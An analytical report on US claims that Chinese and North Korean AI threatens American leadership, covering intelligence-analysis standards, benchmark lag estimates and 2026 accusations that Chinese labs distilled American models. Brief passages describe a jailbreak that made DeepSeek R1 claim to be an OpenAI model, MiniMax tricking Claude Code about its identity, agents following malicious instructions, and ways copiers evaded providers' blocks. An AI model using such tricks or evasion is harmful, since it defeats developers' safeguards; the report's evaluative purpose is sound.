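# Chinese and North Korean AI as a Threat to US Technological Leadership: The Claims and How They Are Assessed

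## What the threat claims say and how analysts test them

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. US officials, AI companies and security firms say that China threatens American technological leadership by building rival systems, stealing the technology to do so and using AI in state hacking. Their warnings also mention North Korea, though more often for hacking and theft than for building AI. Some of these claims are based on a jury's verdict or company records, others on little more than an official's word, and speakers tend to combine several of them.

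John Moolenaar, who chairs a House of Representatives committee on competition with China, gave a typical version on 23 April 2026. "China is deliberately trying to steal AI models, because it is behind us," Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). To keep the American advantage, the chairman promised to modernise export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. In its full form the claim has five parts:

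1. The rival is close.
2. Theft is what brought it close.
3. Its government directs the theft.
4. The result harms the United States.
5. A given policy would help.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. In 2025, a report by Moolenaar's committee on the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the American lead at closer to three months than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. But a close rival may have caught up largely through its own work. Kyle Chan, who testified to the same committee in April 2026, described Chinese laboratories that have made efficiency central to their research, largely because they are short of chips. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, as calling theft "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, though that part could be large or small.

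Proof of a theft does not establish who ordered it. A company can copy a competitor for profit, and its government may have ordered the copying, ignored it or not known about it. Joseph Lin (2026), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described Chinese contractors who hacked both at state direction and on their own initiative, then sold what they stole to several state customers. Although Lin runs a security company, Twenty Technologies, he advised against treating all this activity as the work of one actor. ASIS International quotes the House committee as calling the copying of American models "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed". "State-adjacent" could describe almost any large Chinese firm, and the phrase does not identify who directs the copying.

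Harm needs separate evidence, because a company losing sales to a cheap copy is a different injury from a country losing a military edge. A remedy can also fail even if all the earlier claims are true. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) finds that Chinese firms extract capabilities from American models by fraud, but the four bills it lists deal with chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access. A separate bill, which Moolenaar co-sponsored, does address the copying. Helen Toner warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that some ways of preventing such copying could backfire, for instance by making American companies less competitive.

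### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by processing huge quantities of text and other data on specialised chips, which requires a lot of computing power, or compute. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says a leading model's file is several terabytes. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal these open-weight models, although their developers may have used something stolen to train them.

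"Stealing AI" can therefore mean several things. An intruder who copies the weights has the whole model. An algorithmic secret may be only a sentence of know-how, which an employee can also take to a new job. Stolen chip designs are of little use without a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those. Most of the recent accusations concern a fourth act, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Toner explains that distilling a competitor's model cannot capture all of it, but can let the copier speed up or skip parts of its own training.

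### How intelligence analysts are meant to write

US intelligence agencies have a common rule for stating uncertain things. It is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. An analyst who gives a probability must take the words from one of two matching sets:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
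|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. It means a probability of 55% to 80%, so an analyst with sound judgement who calls a hundred things likely will be wrong about 20 to 45 of them. A claim made up of several likely parts is less probable still. Suppose an analyst thinks each of the five parts above is likely, given that the parts before it hold. The probability that all five hold is the product of the five probabilities, which lies between 0.55⁵ (about 5%) and 0.80⁵ (about 33%), so the full claim is unlikely even at the top of that range. For its probability to exceed 50%, the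 five probabilities would have to average about 87%.

Confidence is separate from probability. It describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and analysts grade it high, moderate or low. In a research note that the government released in 2024, the National Intelligence University illustrates the difference with two invented countries. An analyst can reasonably hold with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it makes no sense to hold with low confidence that Sylvania almost certainly will invade, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

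The directive also requires analysts to describe their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias, and to distinguish information from assumptions, which they use to frame an argument or fill a gap in the information. If a judgement depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Analysts should weigh other explanations and identify the signs that would change their minds. They must not shape a judgement to support a policy, so the fifth part of the claim, the remedy, is for politicians to decide.

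In practice, analysts apply the directive loosely. It never defined the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about the criteria and seemed to default to "moderate". A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny share of thousands of assessments used the directive's framework. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has to follow the directive. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the House committee concluded in 2025 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful" distillation. "Highly likely" is not on the directive's scale, and "unlawful" is a legal conclusion, whereas Toner describes the American companies' own finding as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

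### Rewriting an accusation

The claim that China is stealing American AI goes further than its best-known official source, a memo of 23 April 2026 by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. The memo, as quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, accuses "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. A fuller quotation by Ian Williams in *The Spectator* says that the government "has information indicating" this, but that information remains secret. Within hours, press reports tied the campaigns more closely to China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors" the same day, and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) blamed China itself.

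An analyst who kept to Directive 203 might write something like this instead:

Several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, very likely used the outputs of American models to train competing ones. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because it rests mainly on usage records from their American competitors, which the public cannot check. It also assumes that the American companies traced the accounts to the right operators. If they did not, the copying may have been done by companies other than those named. The copying very likely brought some benefit but is unlikely to be the main cause of Chinese progress. The Chinese government likely knew of the copying, but the public evidence does not settle whether the government ordered it.

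The grades are debatable. Toner, whose testimony supplies most of the evidence here, calls the case for distillation strong but doubts that it is the sole or even primary reason Chinese developers keep up. The line on government knowledge is based on a joint advisory of September 2026, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported the practice, another analyst could defend "almost certainly" for the opening sentence. An outside audit of the companies' records would raise confidence, and proof that a ministry had paid for the accounts would require rewriting the last line.

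### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everyone who supplies evidence in these disputes has a stake in them. Court records are the best source for what one person did, because prosecutors must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt and the defence can challenge the documents and witnesses. In January 2026, according to Toner, Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files while working at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. That verdict does not show how much anyone in China gained from the files. An indictment is weaker evidence because it gives only the prosecution's side. Prosecutors also prefer cases they expect to win, so convictions are a poor guide to how common theft is.

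Company logs can show which accounts sent which queries, and how many. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counted over 16 million interactions from more than 24,000 accounts in the campaigns it attributed to three Chinese firms. Anthropic observed these counts, but it inferred that the interactions were attempts at distillation and that the three firms were behind the accounts. Anthropic is both the injured party and a competitor of the firms it accuses.

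Intelligence from unnamed officials can cover things that logs don't record, such as orders and motives. But it is the hardest evidence to check, because the officials choose what to release and when, and readers never learn which contrary reports were left out. In the late 1950s, for example, secret estimates wrongly suggested that the Soviet Union led the US in rockets, the so-called "missile gap."

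Security vendors publish statistics on attacks, but they count the attacks that their customers suffered and their products detected, and they sell protection against those attacks. Official figures can be just as weak as evidence. Lin's testimony repeats a 2024 statement by the FBI's director that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least fifty to one, then adds that the "precise ratio matters less" than the reality behind it. But the ratio matters a good deal if it is the evidence for that reality.

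Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models, help analysts judge how close the rival is to the US but are almost no help in explaining how it got there. Developers want high scores and can train for the test, so results from independent testers deserve more weight. State media show what a government wants people to believe, and sometimes what it plans. They matter most for North Korea, where outsiders can see little else. A report that the country's leader inspected an AI-guided drone is decent evidence that such drones are a priority, but it does little to show that the drone works.

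### China and North Korea in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the agencies' joint yearly report, calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Neither statement carries a probability or a confidence level. The 2025 edition said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to that end, as the newspaper Dawn reported. Directive 203 calls for changes of judgement to be noted in recurring reports, and the 2026 text gives no reason for the new wording. Perhaps the agencies now treat the goal as a fact that needs no estimate of probability.

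The assessment gives no figure for how close China has come. It says the United States leads in AI and attributes China's progress in spreading the technology to talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, but does not list theft among the causes. Elsewhere the agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, without connecting this to AI secrets. They state without qualification that AI progress by "other global powers" is challenging American competitiveness and security advantages. The only sentence on Chinese AI that gives a likelihood makes a modest claim, that China will "likely" (a probability of 55 to 80%) keep the United States dependent on it in sectors such as critical minerals while speeding up efforts to reduce its own dependence in semiconductors and AI.

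The assessment's omission of AI theft is only weak evidence that the agencies doubted it, because the public version is short and the agencies give policymakers more in classified form. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment underestimates America's adversaries, particularly on cyber risks. Still, the document cannot be cited as the agencies' backing for the claim that China stole its way to near parity.

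The assessment presents North Korea as a hacker and an infiltrator. The agencies call its cyber programme "sophisticated and agile", describe IT workers who use false credentials to get jobs at unwitting companies, and estimate that its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Tulsi Gabbard (2026) told the Senate as Director of National Intelligence that cryptocurrency theft alone "probably" brought in $2 billion in 2025. Neither text mentions a North Korean AI system. The closest reference is Gabbard's forecast that advances in AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats from North Korea, as well as from China, Russia, Iran and criminal gangs.

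## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The first of the threat claim's five parts, that the rival is close, is the easiest to measure. It got the most attention in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a very large open-weight model called Kimi K3. China seemed to be "rapidly erasing America's lead", according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought the gap could narrow within "weeks". David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. He cited the fact that a Chinese model had topped Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for web programming, for the first time, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case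 against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks was also arguing for light regulation of American developers.

An American model ranks first on all the main composite indexes of 2026. Estimates of how far the best Chinese model trails range from one to eight months, depending heavily on what analysts measure and how they count. These results do not support the idea that China is about to overtake the United States.

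### How to compute a lag

To measure the lag, an analyst chooses a score on a benchmark or on an index that combines several. The lag is the time between the first American model reaching that score and the first Chinese model reaching it.

The research group Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores exactly 150. The first Chinese models to score higher were Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, at 150.2, both released on 20 April 2026. At this level, the lag is 256 days, or a little over eight months.

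An analyst can also measure the lag from the first American model to beat Kimi K2.6's score. That was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5, making the lag 153 days, or five months. Both calculations are correct. Models come out at intervals and rarely have equal scores, so an analyst can count back either to the last American model that scored below the Chinese one or to the first that scored above it.

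Epoch's own headline figure is shorter because it allows for error in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model won in at least 5% of comparisons on randomly resampled data. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score. These figures compare open models with closed ones, but the best open models of that period were Chinese. Epoch's separate comparison by country found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

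Changing the benchmark makes an even bigger difference. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured Kimi K3 on the ECI and on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the same company's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. Together with two single tests, they give five answers for one model:

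| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena | First place | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third, behind two American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Level with the best American score of late April | 95 days, counted to the release of the weights |
| ECI (preliminary) | 155.5 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | Over 7 months |

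Sacks cited the top row in his warning. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and Kimi K3 is good at both. The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results, so a high score on an easy one adds little. The ECI is the better guide to overall capability, though scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's ECI score from only a handful of early results.

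### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones. That November it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind. In the most detailed evaluation, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

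CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from school examinations. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than 90% of the time. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

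DeepSeek's own report suggests a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks it chose, CAISI calculates, V4 would rank alongside Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI differ over which tests to count. Neither seems to have misreported a score, since CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on that test (90% against 96%) and on competition mathematics, but falls far behind on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79%), a programming test called PortBench (44% against 78%) and a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%).

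CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and it kept PortBench's tasks private, so DeepSeek could not have trained for them. These are reasons to prefer CAISI's figure to DeepSeek's own. But CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, two of which contain only one test each, so the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 does worst carry half the weight of the nine it took. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science would find a much shorter lag. CAISI also has a brief to advance American leadership in AI, although finding a long lag would weaken an alarmist case.

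Kimi K3 got a faster and narrower test. Moonshot claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), set that claim against *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a week after the launch. The testers asked models to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The assessment covers only hacking, so it refutes a claim of parity in every area but does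 not show how far behind Kimi K3 is at anything else.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag in hacking ability shrank and then held roughly steady. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both ends of the newer range come from tests of GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It did as well as American models four months older on short tasks, and as well as one nearly seven months older in long simulated attacks. AISI trusts the short-task comparison more because it uses many more tasks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Moonshot's newest model comparable to an Anthropic model from June and concluded that the gap had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months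 behind on cyber*, which used Epoch's separate hacking index, found a somewhat longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

Raschka gives the newest figure for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. The lag is always shortest on the day of a Chinese release. The gap in points also grows after a release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index at the start of September. Three months later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a gap of 11 to 12 points, although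 Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index.

Chinese developers would have to improve faster than American ones for long enough to close the gap before they could overtake them. Mozilla's report contains some evidence that they might. It uses data from METR, which rates a model by the longest task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a lead of about 4.4 months. But the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

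Such trends are fragile. Dborin's *Prediction* used a popular chart of the Intelligence Index to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The trend lines in scaling01's analysis cross in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index and never on the ECI. On this evidence, an overtaking within the next year is unlikely, but confidence in that judgement is low because one unusually good or bad release could change either trend.

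### What the figures leave out

Most of the known errors make the lag look too short. The largest is probably that trackers date American models by their public release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in an earlier version, by 24 February 2026. The public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Counting from February would add 105 days to a lag measured at that level. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, and nobody outside knows how good they are. But scaling01 believes that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the true gap.

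Developers can also tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Choosing which results to publish can also make the gap look smaller. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking or the handling of very long documents. Even on this list, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 benchmarks.

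Other errors make the lag look too long. Trackers that follow open-weight models would miss a stronger Chinese model whose developer kept the weights private. That has probably mattered little so far, because in Epoch's data from spring 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored below the open Kimi K2.6. Raschka measures the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro to the release of its weights in November, but Moonshot had launched the model in October, and counting to the launch would bring the lag under two months. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited that model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a test of hacking may underrate what the company can build.

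Chinese models are cheaper to use for some tasks but not all. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack. The saving was smaller when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. A country also needs enough chips to run many copies of a model at once. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (another name for Z.ai) did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lag measured in months does not reflect that difference, or show whether a developer caught up through its own research or partly through distillation.

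### Absolute capability

Some analysts would judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. Remler (2026) makes this case in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, arguing that a model that can run a hacking campaign on its own endangers the United States whether or not an American model is better at it. Remler also thinks rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it narrows. The report counts seven Chinese developers with formidable models (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu). Remler argues that these models can cause harm if the Chinese state uses them directly or if they spread abroad until other countries depend on them.

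The British tests are good evidence for this view. Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders, yet in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole simulated break-in, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. A five-month lag does little to protect such networks. Some dangers also come from a model's weaknesses, which measuring its lag in capability would not reveal. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

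But the gap still matters to AISI, which treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. It also matters to the claim assessed here, because American leadership is measured against other countries. A Chinese model can be dangerous while the United States keeps its lead, and losing the lead would not by itself make any model more dangerous. Remler also concedes that some of the risks come with any capable model that lacks safeguards. An American open-weight model of equal strength would carry those risks too, so the case against Chinese models in particular depends on how the Chinese government would use them.

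One of Remler's complaints was that the Commerce Department assessed Chinese models too slowly. It had published only three assessments by June 2026, and Remler proposed a limit of 72 hours after each model's release. The July assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days, longer than the proposed limit, but it came out four days before Moonshot published the weights.

### Open models and adoption

China already leads in open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and scores 323 on the Progress Index, against 337 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka estimates China's lead at about three months. American companies keep their strongest models closed, so this lead partly reflects what they choose to release.

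Adoption is harder to measure, because people can download a model and run it without telling its developer. Remler reports that Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot passed 50 million daily users in China during a wave of giveaways over the Lunar New Year of 2026. Remler also reports that in March, millions of people in China connected OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, to Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Both are signs of strong demand in China, but they give little information about adoption elsewhere.

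Price explains much of the appeal of open models. Mozilla put the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price in September. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that open models bring large savings once they can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to gain share in repetitive automation and calls the story that China will surely catch up too simple.

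Wide use gives China less control than it might seem to. A company that runs Kimi on its own servers sends no data to Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot switch the model off. Remler worries more about what remains in the model, such as Communist Party ideology and security flaws that Chinese intelligence could exploit. Moonshot also earns nothing from a free download, and Lambert argues that developers need real revenue to attract investment for their next models.

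## The charge that Chinese companies copy American models' outputs

People who make the threat claim say Chinese models are only months behind because of theft. Most of the accusations in 2026 were of distillation, which here means training a model on another model's outputs. There is good public evidence that several Chinese companies did this with American models. The evidence that they depend on distillation is much weaker, and officials have not publicly accused the Chinese government of ordering it.

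### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the method under the name "distillation" in 2015, as a way to transfer the skill of a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct token. In distillation, the student is also trained on the teacher's probabilities for all the other tokens, which indicate how close each one is to being right.

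Those probabilities are often too lopsided to teach much, so the method softens them with a "temperature", T:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 70%, 22% and 7%. The student then learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its errors:

L = (1 − α) · [−log s_c(1)] + α · T² · [−Σᵢ tᵢ(T) · log sᵢ(T)]

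Here t is the teacher's probabilities, s the student's, and c the correct answer. The first term grows as the student gives the correct answer less probability, and the second grows as the student's probabilities move away from the teacher's. α sets their relative weight, and T² keeps the second term's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises.

A paying customer of Claude or ChatGPT normally gets text, without the full list of probabilities. A copier therefore has to train the student on the teacher's written answer, y, to a prompt, x:

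L = −Σₜ log s(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training a model on another model's answers uses the same calculation as training on human writing. Nathan Lambert prefers to call the practice training on "synthetic data", according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Each answer is a random sample from the probabilities that the copied model assigns to possible answers. Over many samples, the frequency of each answer approaches its probability, so a copier can recover some of what the company withholds by collecting many answers.

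### Early suspicions about DeepSeek

DeepSeek first came under suspicion before it was famous. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the paid channel through which software queries a model. DeepSeek released its V3 model that December and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and V3 had apparently cost only $5.6 million to train. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

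Little of that evidence was public. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the House committee on China that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. In an experiment in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), R1 called itself an OpenAI model after researchers gave it a science-fiction story meant to bypass its instructions.

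Such slips are weak evidence, because by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It credits R1's reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. R1-Zero, an experimental version, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition this way, without first training on worked examples.

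DeepSeek used thousands of example answers to make the final R1 more readable, and these could have included text from American models. Mahmood thinks the company's researchers likely took a few thousand samples from American models through a few accounts. Mahmood cites DeepSeek's paper, but the paper does not say that the examples came from an American model.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the House committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their requests behind outside routing services. But in a passage that Defense One (2026) quotes, OpenAI described what it had seen as "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation, which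 is a weaker claim than saying DeepSeek had trained a model on those outputs.

Eleven days later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company gave figures for three Chinese developers:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies | Request data led to specific researchers |
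| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. It also had Claude grade answers, so that a model in training could learn from Claude's grades without copying its wording.

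Anthropic gives fairly detailed evidence that these companies were responsible. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. There is also good evidence of intent in the requests from DeepSeek's accounts, which asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already given. This makes most sense as a way to produce training data.

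The counts are less certain. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so users there go through resellers, which Anthropic says mix distillation with other customers' requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to American officials, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Some of its 13 million exchanges may therefore have been ordinary programming work, which would still break Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

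The White House memorandum of 23 April named no companies. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, wrote that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times.

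Anthropic then made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June seen by Reuters. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 a day for each of the almost 25,000 accounts involved, so most of the accounts could have looked normal on their own.

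On 22 July, Kratsios named a company for the first time. He wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew. The same day, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

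### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

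Those totals are less striking than they sound. A million exchanges of a thousand tokens each add up to a billion tokens, and Anthropic alone had reported over 45 million exchanges. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, though a model can learn more from a good worked answer than from the same amount of ordinary web text.

The agencies say the Chinese companies use grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks one. They also say that the companies check whether the answers they receive have been deliberately degraded, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

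This detail fits what the American companies had reported and makes the basic charge more credible. But it may not be independent confirmation. The White House had promised in April to share information with the companies, so the agencies may be relying partly on the same usage records.

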